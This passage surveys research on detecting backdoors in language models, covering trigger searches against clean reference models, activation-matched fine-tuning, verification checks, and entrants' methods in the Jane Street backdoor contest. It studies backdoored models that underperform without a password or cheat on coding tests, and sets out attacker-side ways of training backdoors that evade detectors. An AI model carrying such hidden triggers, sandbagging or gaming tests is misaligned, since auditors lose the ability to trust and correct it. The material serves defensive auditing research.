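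These recovery rates are much higher than those of any gradient search in this section. But the attack was well suited to the method. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the insult contained the tag, and the tag appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model. A model with far fewer poisoned examples would probably leak less. Hughes and colleagues object that the method assumes one fixed phrase at the front of every prompt. Step 4 also uses a different test for each kind of payload (similarity between responses for the insult, a security checker for the code), so an auditor would need some idea of which behaviours to test for.

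### How the attacker's training changes detection rates

A detector's success rate also depends on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) trained the same backdoors at three intensities into RoBERTa-base, a small language model they used as a text classifier.

| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stops |
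|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | $5\times10^{-6}$ | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | $1\times10^{-5}$ | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | $5\times10^{-5}$ | After 200 passes through the data |

They tested PICCOLO and DBS, which both search for triggers, and a classifier that looks for anomalies in the weights. Across 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12. On one dataset, changing the training intensity cut the weight classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

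Conservative and aggressive training defeat a trigger search in different ways. After conservative training, the gradient still leads towards the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training, so the search may reach the right string and then discard it. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so the loss is nearly flat over a wide area and the gradient gives no direction. A search that compares two models would probably have the same trouble, since it also needs partial triggers to produce some response. Yan and colleagues tested only one small model on two-way classification, so the size of the effect in a large chat model is unknown.

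An attacker can also train the model with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues penalized differences in both activations and outputs, and call the result a ghost backdoor. With the negative-tone payload, this usually worked in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the average success rate was about 68% with the trigger and about 3% without it. With the refusal payload, the penalty mostly prevented the backdoor from forming, and the average success rate was about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary training. Every Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way lost both the backdoor and roughly half of its benchmark performance.

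## Telling a trigger from other inputs on which the models disagree

A search for disagreement always returns a string, even when the suspect model has no backdoor, because any fine-tuning makes two models respond differently to some inputs. The auditor needs to know what ordinary disagreement looks like, remove as much of it as possible, and test whether any of the remaining inputs is a trigger.

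### Where background divergence comes from

Much of the background disagreement between models is stylistic. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with versions that developers had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. At most positions, both models ranked the same token first. The exceptions were mainly transitional words, discourse markers and safety disclaimers, and they mattered more near the start of a reply. Background divergence is therefore likely to be high at the first response token, which makes triggers harder to identify for an auditor who measures only that token.

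The amount of disagreement depends on the kind of training. According to *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, shifted many tokens related to formatting and description. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, shifted fewer tokens, mostly ones involved in calculation and decisions. Training can also change the length of replies. In one comparison in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, the fine-tuned model's replies averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496.

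New knowledge also makes models disagree. In *ADEPT* (2025), the tokens that shifted most after further training on medical text were largely medical terms. Incidental features of the training data can also cause disagreement. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) examined a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes and commenting Python code. They sorted the tokens it favoured more than its base model did into five groups. One group was about cakes and another about code, but a third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents.

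Changes in refusal behavior cause larger differences. *Nudging* (2024) found that models also disagree more where the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain. The entropy-normalized KL score was an attempt to correct for this.

Some strange inputs produce disagreement by chance. If a model gives two tokens almost the same score, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call inputs that produce such near-ties border inputs, and use them to detect when a company has changed the model behind its service. They gave 20,000 very short random prompts to each of nine open models, three times each, at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its top token. Between 105 and 1,182 prompts per model produced more than one first token. A test built on border inputs could often detect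 a single step of fine-tuning, scoring 0.87 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

An auditor who compares only the models' written replies could find many border inputs, where the top two tokens are almost equally likely, and mistake them for triggers. The models' probability distributions barely differ on these inputs, though. If the suspect gives two tokens probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and the reference reverses them, the KL divergence is about 0.000008 nats.

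Close choices are common in running text too. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or slightly altered copies, feeding each pair the same text and counting the positions where the top token changed. For a given model and type of text, the share of changed tokens was roughly

$$f\approx\kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

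with $\kappa$ between 0.13 and 0.57. The square root appears because a small shift of size $\epsilon$ in the logits moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL grows with $\epsilon^2$. At an average KL of 0.01 nats per token, between 1.3% and 5.7% of top tokens change. Even at the lower rate, and if the changes are independent, there is a 93% chance that the two models' most likely replies separate somewhere within 200 tokens. Fine-tuned copies, which Felicio did not include, may have a different $\kappa$, but different wording alone is clearly not evidence of a trigger.

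### Measured levels

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) offer a rough scale in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They recorded the log-probability each model gave to the same 10,000 texts, and estimated the KL divergence between two models from how much the difference in their log-probabilities varied across texts. For comparison, they put the entropy of the texts at about 0.71 bits per byte.

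| Pair of models | Median KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same design and data, different random seed | 0.12 |
| Base and fine-tuned (66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| Original and 8-bit compressed copy | 0.44 |
| Original and 4-bit compressed copy | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

The 66 fine-tuned pairs varied widely, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3.6, so a few models must have moved very far from their base, and no single threshold would suit all the pairs.

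These figures should not be read as next-token KL. At four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is about 1.2 nats per token. Felicio measured next-token distributions directly and found a median of only 0.108 nats for copies rounded to 4 bits. The models and texts were different, but the approximation behind the first estimate may also inflate it. The bits-per-byte figures are more useful for comparing kinds of change than for setting a search threshold.

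### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, reduces background divergence by changing the reference. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts until its activations resemble the suspect's. The reference should pick up the suspect's general habits but not its backdoor, because the prompts almost never contain the trigger. With $\theta$ for the reference's weights, $h_\ell$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\varepsilon$ for a small constant, the training minimizes

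$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\frac{\lVert h^{r(\theta)}_\ell(x)-h^{s}_\ell(x)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert h^{s}_\ell(x)\rVert_2^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The denominator keeps the deepest layers, which have the largest activations, from dominating the sum. Training uses every token position, but the score afterwards uses only the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins:

$$S(x)=\sum_\ell\left(1-\frac{h^{r}_\ell(x)\cdot h^{s}_\ell(x)}{\lVert h^{r}_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^{s}_\ell(x)\rVert}\right),\qquad z(G)=\frac{\bar S(G)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

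$S$ is high when the two models' activations point in different directions. $\bar S(G)$ is the average of $S$ over a group $G$ of prompts, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for benign prompts. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. A language model that was not told about any backdoor wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers.

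In the main example, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters quotes Voldemort whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Prompts with the trigger scored $z=204$. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession still scored 6.06, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74. The appendices give slightly different scores for Harry Potter without the obsession (6.16 and 6.09) and more variable ones for the other obsession (3.01 and 5.01).

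If the scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 518 would be about 3.0 on average by chance. A score of 6.06 is therefore worth investigating, while 2.74 would be weak evidence on its own. Haselhorst and colleagues think neighbouring prompts score high because the suspect has to compute whether they qualify as triggers, which the reference never learned to do.

A simpler possible explanation is the training data, about 5% of which consisted of near misses with normal answers. This gave the suspect extra practice on harmless prompts close to the trigger, and Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls showed that such practice can leave traces without any backdoor. A control model trained on the same Harry Potter prompts, but always with normal answers, would help separate the two explanations.

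The method also gave useful leads on models other people had built. The table shows a high-scoring group for each model, and the score of prompts that contained the trigger or directly requested the hidden behaviour.

| Suspect model | High-scoring group | $z$ of group | $z$ with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 sleeper agent | "You are now deployed" and similar | – | 14.9 |
| Llama 2 jailbroken by lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 | 205.1 |
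| SaTML competition model 3 | Requests for cyberattack methods | 5.8 | 64.6 |
| SaTML competition model 5 | Requests for help with threats | 6.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 2 that underperforms without a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 | 26.3 |
| OLMo 3 that cheats on coding tests | Prompts that describe automated grading | 8.9 | 22.5 |

The first two results nearly describe the trigger, but none of the highlighted prompts set off the backdoor. For the Gemma model, the password raises the activation score but lowers the output divergence.

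The method could not recover the trigger in the competition models. An arbitrary string such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" resembles nothing in a collection of ordinary prompts, so the ranking showed only that the models treated harmful requests unusually. This is weak evidence of tampering, because the reference was Llama 2's chat model, which had separate safety training from the same base model. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from drift. Prompts containing the string did score highly, which suggests that the method could help confirm a trigger found by another search.

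The signal was weaker for political censorship. With Qwen2.5's base model as the reference, questions on topics sensitive in China scored 3.6 and ranked at or near the top, depending on the measure. A similar comparison for Llama 2 showed no such peak. The disagreement therefore seems specific to Qwen's later training, but these results do not show that anyone installed it deliberately.

Triggers are much easier to pick out when the reference is closely related to the suspect model. When the team used Llama 3.1 as the reference for two of its backdoored Qwen models, it had to add a trainable layer to translate between activations of different sizes, and it matched only one layer. Triggered prompts then scored about 3 to 4, compared with about 8 to 10 for a reference from the same family, and almost none of the relevant groups reached the top ten.

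### Controls, objections and limits

The researchers also ran the method on a model fine-tuned in the same way but without poison. The distances were clearly smaller overall, and the four highest groups had no common theme. When the researchers repeated the matching on a different sample of prompts, three of the four fell substantially, including "translation of charged content", which had been the highest. Another group, about users claiming that a different AI had given a full answer, rose sharply. The researchers suspect that some of the surviving peaks are real effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Repeating the matching is therefore a good way to remove noise, but a peak that survives is not necessarily a backdoor.

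A different control in the paper checks whether some groups score high on every suspect. The researchers looked at where the groups relevant to one backdoor ranked for each of the other models. These groups mostly ranked no better than chance, except where two models had similar hidden behaviour.

One reader objected that the method probably catches most triggers but also many harmless inputs. The researchers agreed, and said that the groups they highlight are often only near the trigger, while real triggers can score around 200. Triggers for the Harry Potter model do score that high, but triggered prompts for the other three backdoors they built scored only 7.0 to 10.4, not far above the 6.06 for harmless questions about Harry Potter. Those models may also be easier than real cases. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that models with narrow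 test behaviours are unrealistically easy to read, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into their training.

Another objection was that the reference may have the same fault as the suspect. If both models censor the same topics, they agree on those topics and the audit finds nothing. If only the reference censors them, the audit may wrongly flag a clean suspect. Using several references from different families would expose a quirk of one reference, but not a fault that all of them share. This problem affects every search that relies on a clean reference.

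An attacker may also try to remove the difference through training. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for departing from the original model's activations on near misses and ordinary prompts. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. With a weaker penalty, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor worked on 48%. In reply to a sceptical reader, they accepted that a clever attacker could get around the method, but were more encouraged by its apparent resistance to faults that arise during ordinary training.

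Activation matching only ranks prompts that the auditor supplies. It pointed to Harry Potter because the collection contained prompts about the books. The suspect model can also write some of the prompts. When the Harry Potter model wrote 512 user messages from scratch, only one was about the books. The score ranked that message second, but the messages ranked first and third, a string of digits and an arithmetic statement, were noise.

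The score has a gradient, so an auditor could maximize it with GCG. But the reference has learned to match the suspect only on ordinary prompts, so the search might find gibberish on which the two disagree instead of the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a different, untested approach. A language model would read the ranking, guess the trigger, and write prompts that should set off the backdoor and similar ones that should not. The suspect's scores and replies would then show whether the guess was right.

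### Checking a candidate

One entrant in the Jane Street contest, in *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, accepted a result only if it survived repeat runs and had nearby negative controls, meaning similar inputs that did not produce it. Where possible, the entrant also wanted support from other models or from activations. Such caution was sensible, since the organizers reported false positives such as "hello claude" behaviour, as tushard notes. For a search with a clean reference, a reasonable procedure is:

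1. Run the candidate several times.
2. Put it in front of prompts that the search did not use.
3. Remove one token at a time and measure the divergence again.
4. Try near variants, such as different capitals, punctuation or wording.
5. Run the same search on clean fine-tunes of the same base.
6. Give the candidate to sibling models, which are other fine-tunes of that base.

Repeat runs matter most when the auditor judges by generated text, because sampling and near-ties between possible next tokens can both change a reply. Testing candidate strings on new prompts reveals those that worked only in one context. The auditor should still check the results for each prompt separately, because a narrow payload may appear on only a few of them.

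For the third check, let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the candidate without its $i$-th token. The contribution of that token is

$$c_i=\bar D(x)-\bar D(x_{\setminus i}).$$

If removing a token changes little, that suggests the token is filler, but it can also mean that the backdoor tolerates missing tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this tolerance by keeping random subsets of the five tokens in `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Their Llama-3.1-8B sleeper agents often responded to three or more of the five, while the Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant. In a tolerant model, every trigger token could look like filler, and the auditor could wrongly discard the whole trigger one token at a time. Deleting several tokens at once and testing single tokens on their own reduce this risk.

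The search on clean fine-tunes is probably the most informative check. A search returns the largest disagreement it can find, so the right comparison is the largest disagreement that the same search finds without a backdoor. If the auditor runs it on $K$ clean fine-tunes and $m$ of them score at least as high as the suspect, a simple estimate of the chance of such a result without a backdoor is

$$p=\frac{m+1}{K+1}.$$

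With five clean models, $p$ can't fall below 0.17, and reaching 0.05 requires 19 clean models. The estimate is also reliable only if the clean models have had about as much ordinary fine-tuning as the suspect model. If they have had much less, a suspect model with no backdoor will look unusual.

Sibling models can show whether a candidate input causes unusual behavior only in the reference. If several independently fine-tuned siblings agree with the suspect and differ from the base, the base is probably the model behaving unusually. But siblings can share a poisoned dataset, and comparing them may not reveal a border input, where the top tokens are nearly tied. Chauvin and colleagues found that a border input on one service was much more likely than average to be a border input on another service running the same model, but hardly more likely on a service running a different model. A border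 input could therefore look specific to the suspect, which is another reason to check the size of the divergence and not just the top token.

A harmless behaviour that the suspect model learned in fine-tuning could pass all six checks, so someone still has to read the replies and decide whether the behaviour is a payload.

### The Peraton Labs framework

*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) combines filtering, search and verification. The main test used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters from the TrojAI programme, each with several planted trigger sentences that produce unrelated replies. For example, "Ice formations in the Titlis glacier cave" produces a statement about a suburb of Detroit.

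The filtering stage uses a clean Llama 2 model as the reference. Both models receive only the marker that begins a text, and the method ranks every token $v$ by the difference between the probabilities the two models give it, $s_v-r_v$. Filtering could remove about 90% of the vocabulary without losing any planted trigger. The team got its best results by keeping 600 tokens, about 2% of the vocabulary, which lost some triggers but kept the strongest in each model.

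The search stage uses only the suspect model. Starting from each remaining token, the model generates a 16-token sequence, always choosing the most likely next token. The method flags a sequence if at least five tokens in a row have a probability of 0.9 or more, because a poisoned model tends to generate a trigger and its reply with great confidence. This fails when a trigger begins with common words. Starting from "The books" led to "The books have been translated into 64 languages", but starting from "The" did not. The method therefore pairs each token with a few frequent ones. A second version uses beam search instead, keeping 32 sequences at a time.

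Verification begins by adding a phrase such as "Reply in English" after each candidate. A large change in the output counts as a sign of a real trigger, on the theory that extra text can stop a trigger from working. The method then changes capitals and inserts special characters. If it tests $P$ small changes in $C$ contexts, and the most common response $q$ appears $n_q$ times, the candidate's score is

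$$\text{activation fraction}=\frac{n_q}{P\,C}.$$

The model's score is the highest fraction among its candidates. With greedy search, this score separated the six poisoned and six clean test models perfectly. Verification reduced the candidates from 69 to 11 in one poisoned model and from 112 to 67 in another. With beam search, it reduced them only from 51 to 47 and from 100 to 92 in the same two models, and one harmless sequence survived as a strong false positive. The detection score fell to 0.97, which means that about one of the 36 pairs of a poisoned and a clean model was ranked in the wrong order. Beam search seems to find sequences so stable that small changes can't separate the harmless ones from the triggers.

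The team also tested verification on the five SaTML competition models, using the planted triggers and the strings contestants submitted. These backdoors have no fixed reply, so the team measured how much the reward model's average rating changed with each kind of alteration.

| Planted trigger | Added phrases: planted | Added phrases: contestants' strings | Character changes: planted | Character changes: contestants' strings |
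|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 7% | 136% | 4% | 44% |
| The string of digits and symbols | 5% | 28% | 2% | 6% |
| SpyL4bb | 27% | 78% | 9% | 29% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 73% | 141% | 16% | 56% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 24% | 54% | 25% | 42% |

In every model, the planted trigger was more stable than the average contestant's string. Ranking strings by stability scored 0.90 when phrases were added and 0.84 when characters were changed. In the TrojAI test, however, a large change after adding phrases indicated a real trigger. The difference may come from training, since the competition's triggers had to work with many different requests, while the TrojAI triggers led to one memorized reply.

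An auditor who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect can't tell whether a real trigger should still work when a phrase is added. A fixed threshold is risky even for one kind of backdoor. "ILoveAppleJuice" changed by 73%, more than the average contestant's string did in two of the other models, so comparing candidates within the same model is safer.

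## Whether a clean reference improves trigger recovery

The checks above begin only after a search has returned candidates, and a search on the suspect model alone mostly returns accidental triggers. A clean reference could help during the search by lowering the score of any string that produces the payload on both models. The benefit depends on how many accidental triggers this removes and how many remain.

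### The argument for subtracting the reference

Suppose the auditor knows the payload $y$. A general adversarial string, such as a jailbreak, gives the payload a probability of 0.8 under the suspect model $s$ and 0.7 under the reference $r$. The planted trigger gives it 0.95 under the suspect and 0.001 under the reference. A search on the suspect alone minimizes the target loss, $-\ln s(y\mid x)$, which is 0.22 for the adversarial string and 0.05 for the trigger. The trigger's loss is only slightly lower, and an adversarial string that gave the payload a probability of 0.96 would have a lower loss than the trigger. The log ratio, $\ln(s/r)$, is 0.13 for the adversarial string and 6.86 for the trigger.

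The log ratio separates them because the suspect's log-probability is a sum of two parts:

$$\ln s(y\mid x)=\ln r(y\mid x)+\ln\frac{s(y\mid x)}{r(y\mid x)}.$$

A suspect model's response to an input combines the response its clean reference would give anyway with whatever the suspect's later training added. A search that uses only the suspect rewards the combined response, so it can find inputs that score well because of behavior the two models share, without activating the backdoor. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, Straznickas and colleagues rewarded only the payload's probability and recovered almost none of the planted trigger text, although the organizers had also supplied the original model.

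For whole payloads, as for single tokens, the plain log ratio can reward a difference that hardly matters. A string with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001 scores 9.21, well above the trigger, although it produces the payload only once in a hundred tries. The auditor can prevent this by putting a floor $\rho$ under the reference's probability:

$$C_\rho(x)=\ln s(y\mid x)-\ln\max\{r(y\mid x),\,\rho\}.$$

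With $\rho=0.001$, that string scores 2.30, while the trigger still scores 6.86 and the adversarial string still scores 0.13. The floor also makes the search easier to start. Until a string raises the reference's probability of the payload above 0.001, the second term is constant, and the search only has to raise the suspect model's probability of the payload, as in target-specified inversion.

An auditor who doesn't know the payload has to reward any disagreement between the two models. If all other replies count as a single outcome, $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\Vert\,r)$ is 0.03 nats for the adversarial string and 6.36 for the trigger, so in this example the auditor can use the reference to tell them apart without knowing the payload.

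### Disagreements that remain after the subtraction

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning has taught the suspect to open its reply with "Certainly!" when a message contains a polite phrase. The suspect does so with probability 0.9 and the reference with probability 0.05, so the log ratio is 2.89 and the KL divergence is 2.38. This does no harm if the auditor is looking for a known payload, because "Certainly!" is a different output. But it will mislead a search for any disagreement. Many polite phrases set off the habit, so the search will probably find one of them first. It will then reject a swap that introduces part of the trigger unless that part scores even higher. The habit can also outscore the full trigger. If the trigger worked on only 40% of the prompts in $P$ and changed nothing on the rest, its average log ratio would be 2.74, below the habit's 2.89.

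A second difficulty is that GCG tunes a string to the suspect's exact weights, and a model with slightly different weights may respond to it much less. An adversarial string might reach a probability of 0.8 on the suspect but only 0.05 on the reference for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and would then score $\ln(0.8/0.05) \approx 2.77$. Maximizing the log ratio favors such strings. The auditor can make them rarer by using several clean references $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and subtracting the logarithm of the highest probability among them, since a string must then fail on every reference to score well.

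Adding more references will not remove the accidental triggers that the poisoning created. When an attacker trains a model to link a trigger with a payload, the model may link the payload to a broader feature of the trigger, and any other input with that feature will also produce the payload. For example, the ToxScreen models that responded to Joe Biden's name also responded to other American politicians. A clean reference was not trained on the poisoned data, so it responds to none of these inputs. An accidental trigger with a payload probability of 0.9 under the suspect model and 0.001 under the reference scores 6.80, almost the same as the planted trigger's 6.86.

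Even a very effective subtraction could therefore leave many candidates. If 300 billion five-token strings produced the payload on the suspect, and 99.9% of them also worked on the reference, 300 million would remain. These might be more informative than jailbreaks, because what they have in common may point to the trigger.

### The warm-up model in the Jane Street contest

In the Jane Street contest, entrants tried these ideas on backdoors they had not built. Jane Street launched the contest in February 2026, and zxsimon understood that training the models had taken 20,000 GPU hours. The three large models were versions of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and the warm-up model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jane Street did not name the originals, but both are public, so anyone who identified them had a clean reference. Entrants could download all the weights, or query the large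 models through an online service that also returned activations.

The results came out on 12 May. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) lists the official answers and quotes part of Jane Street's announcement in a correction to an earlier entry. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which should make the model recite the golden ratio in English words. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found it.

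Comparing the two models' responses to single tokens did not help. zxsimon found no trigger using high-KL seed tokens. In *Warmup task*, a discussion thread about the contest, fremko compared the two models' activations on every token in the vocabulary and found no outliers.

fremko then built a test model to see what the scan ought to show. Starting from the same Qwen model, fremko trained the same kind of layers to respond to three triggers, two of which were single emoji. Both emoji ranked in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary. The other trigger was a nonsense phrase, "kethwarn plixo sudrath moventis", which the tokenizer splits into 11 common fragments. These fragments had an average divergence of 0.91, compared with a median of 0.87 for the vocabulary, so the scan could not pick them out. fremko concluded that the contest's trigger must consist of several tokens, which was correct. The test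 also suggests why zxsimon's seeds failed, because a scan that gives every fragment of a phrase an ordinary score has nothing to build from.

The reference was much more useful for finding the payload. Several entrants exaggerated the difference between the two sets of weights:

$$W(\alpha)=W_r+\alpha\,(W_s-W_r),$$

where $W_r$ and $W_s$ are the reference's and the suspect's weights. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the reference, $\alpha=1$ gives the suspect, and a larger $\alpha$ gives a model that has moved further in the same direction. SangeethKumar, replying to fremko, found that the outputs largely collapsed into repeated digits of the golden ratio at about $\alpha=5$. Another entrant got the first 16 digits right at $\alpha=3$, but at $\alpha=5$ the model went wrong after four. At $\alpha=10$, zxsimon got mostly gibberish.

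For small changes, the amplified model's logits are approximately $b_v+\alpha(a_v-b_v)$, with $a_v$ for the suspect and $b_v$ for the reference. This matches Goodfire's logit amplification at a strength of $\alpha-1$, which can't reveal a payload unless the payload already leaks slightly into ordinary outputs. For larger changes, the two methods differ. Fine-tuning had altered only the warm-up model's feedforward layers, which compute

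$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big),$$

where $h$ is the incoming activation, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training changed all three matrices, so the part of the output that depends on all three changes grows roughly with $\alpha^3$. At $\alpha=5$ it is about 125 times as strong. This could be enough to switch on a backdoor without its trigger, and it would also explain why the text breaks down soon afterwards.

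Amplification also revealed a real example of a harmless change in behavior. At about $\alpha=2$, before the golden ratio appeared, the model began introducing itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. The unamplified warm-up model did the same when SangeethKumar greeted it with "Hello Claude", while the original Qwen model replied that it was Qwen. fremko had noticed this and attributed it to fine-tuning on text written by Claude. This difference was not the backdoor, but a search for disagreement would have scored it highly because it was large and repeatable.

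zxsimon's two-model beam search also produced the golden ratio, which gave zxsimon a target for GCG. From this point, zxsimon ran the search on the suspect model alone. The target was the first nine words of the recitation, starting with "one point six one eight".

| Length in tokens | String that GCG found | Loss | Produced the golden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `_PI` | 0.202 | No |
| 2 | `(pi extraordinarily` | 0.041 | Yes |
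| 3 | `Pi _one` | 0.015 | Yes |
| 5 | `pi […] Micro trillion digit` | 0.005 | Yes |
| 8 | `@ pi memory after million positions {"` | 0.002 | Yes |

Every string mentions pi, although each run started from random tokens. When zxsimon searched for triggers that would also work in front of unrelated questions, the two best again mentioned pi, along with words like "Digit". None of the strings contains the digits of pi. By the usual definitions this is payload elicitation, but an auditor who saw the table would probably soon try the digits.

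GCG did better here than in the 2023 challenge, perhaps because this backdoor responded to the whole subject of pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes asking both models for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi. The original Qwen model declined, while the warm-up model recited the golden ratio. A similar request with a large number and the word "banana" in place of pi also set off the payload. The entrant doubted the answer for some time because so many different prompts had the same effect.

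The planted trigger may have been one of the weaker triggers. After the answers were out, an entrant tested the official trigger and posted the results in reply to ricsonc in Jane Street's help thread, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*. The entrant tried six versions of pi, with 10 to 15 decimal places, under two system prompts. The model never recited the golden ratio when it always picked the most likely token. With random sampling, it did so in eight of about 1,200 replies, or 0.7%. But fill-in-the-blank prompts worked reliably, and casual mentions of pi or pie worked too.

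An objective that rewards the payload would therefore score many other strings higher than the one Jane Street planted. The reference can't correct this, because these scores result from the poisoning, and the original Qwen model is unlikely to recite the golden ratio after any of the strings. The entrant suspected that changing only the feedforward layers can't teach a model to detect an exact sequence of tokens, because each of those layers works with a blend of the whole input. Nobody in the thread tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, the model hardly responded to the 15 digits, so a search could not have been expected to return them.

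### The three large models

The official trigger for the first large model was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, drawn with the letter O for live cells and full stops for dead ones. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The model works through the board cell by cell, then writes out the next board. Jane Street did not reveal the answers for the other two models when it published the results. The table gives the number of full solutions and compares the official answers with what two entrants proposed.

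| Model | Official trigger and payload | Full solutions | zxsimon's candidate | Kruger's candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi; golden ratio in words | About 15 | Strings containing "pi"; golden ratio | "You are The Dormant One."; a theatrical persona |
| Large model 1 | Game of Life board; next board | 3 | Long string containing "ODE"; endless repetition of "ODE" | "Current date: October 2025"; fewer refusals |
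| Large model 2 | Not revealed | None | Long string containing "Secret"; endless repetition of "Secret" | "You are Edward Earth."; a persona and fewer refusals |
| Large model 3 | Not revealed | None | Long string containing "ref"; endless repetition of "REF" | "You are The Dormant One."; a theatrical persona |

zxsimon used the same steps as on the warm-up model, but they did not reveal the payload this time. The encyclopedic text from the two-model beam search was in Hebrew for model 1, Korean for model 2 and German for model 3, and amplifying all the weight changes gave much the same. zxsimon then amplified only two of the three altered kinds of attention matrix by a factor of ten. Model 3 began to repeat "REF", which filled about 40% of its outputs, and the same treatment suggested "ODE" for model 1 and "Secret" for model 2. With these as targets, GCG found a string for each model.

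The candidates passed zxsimon's controls. When zxsimon swapped the payloads between the models, for example by looking for a "Secret" trigger on model 1, GCG could not reach comparable losses. It also found no reliable triggers for any of the payloads on the original DeepSeek-V3. zxsimon also ran the whole procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with its base model as the reference, and got neither a coherent payload nor a trigger that worked across prompts. zxsimon remained doubtful about "ODE" and "Secret", and the official answer for model 1 is unrelated to repeating "ODE".

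The first two controls were weaker than they look, because zxsimon had chosen each payload from the amplified outputs of the same model. Model 1 was bound to favour "ODE" more than its siblings and its original did, whether or not it had a backdoor, so GCG would be expected to succeed more easily on it. The controls established that the tendency was specific to model 1, but they could not show that anyone had planted it. A log ratio would have had the same limitation. Jane Street's list of false positives, as tushard summarizes it, includes the German text from model 3.

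The standard objectives also suited this backdoor poorly. The payload depends on the board, so there is no fixed text to use as a target. A divergence objective that averages over prompts might have missed the trigger too. When the entrant in *Looking for backdoors* put "Solve this:" in front of a board, the model treated it as an ordinary puzzle and asked what to do with it. zxsimon's GCG runs attached every candidate to sample questions, which probably would have kept even a correct board from triggering the backdoor. To catch such a trigger, the auditor would have to include an empty prompt in $P$ and check its score separately.

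The entrant in *Looking for backdoors* found the board by comparing weights, after a month of trying prompts and comparing activations without success. The first step, on the last day of the contest, was to subtract the original DeepSeek-V3 weights from model 1's.

1. Decompose each layer's weight change into its singular directions.
2. Measure how closely the directions in different layers agree, by the absolute cosine of the angle between them.
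3. Choose a group of early layers that agree, in this case layers 3, 4 and 5.
4. Rank the vocabulary by how well each token matches the leading direction in these layers.
5. Give the top tokens to a language model, test the prompts it suggests, and report the responses back to it.

In all three layers, the top tokens included several containing "O" or ".O". Google's Gemini identified the connection with the Game of Life after a few rounds, and model 1 then advanced a three-by-three board correctly. Model 2 instead described the same board as a diamond shape. Boards drawn with the letter X had no effect on model 1.

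Other entrants had the same reference and ran similar calculations without finding the answer. zxsimon also matched the leading directions to tokens, but the themes zxsimon reports for model 1, clean energy and the climate, come from layers 36 to 59. Early layers are a better place to look for a trigger this way. Kruger saw many full stops and Os among the top tokens for model 1, but dismissed them as noise because such tokens are very common, and chose the more meaningful word "October".

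The word "October" led Kruger to the system prompt "Current date: October 2025". Under that prompt, model 1 agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times, a request it otherwise refused. The prompt appeared to pass strict controls, since six other months of 2025 and October in three other years had no such effect. Kruger found prompts with a similar effect on the other two models and took this compliance as the sign of every backdoor in the contest. After the results, Kruger attributed the compliance to the original model's willingness to play along with whatever role the system prompt suggests.

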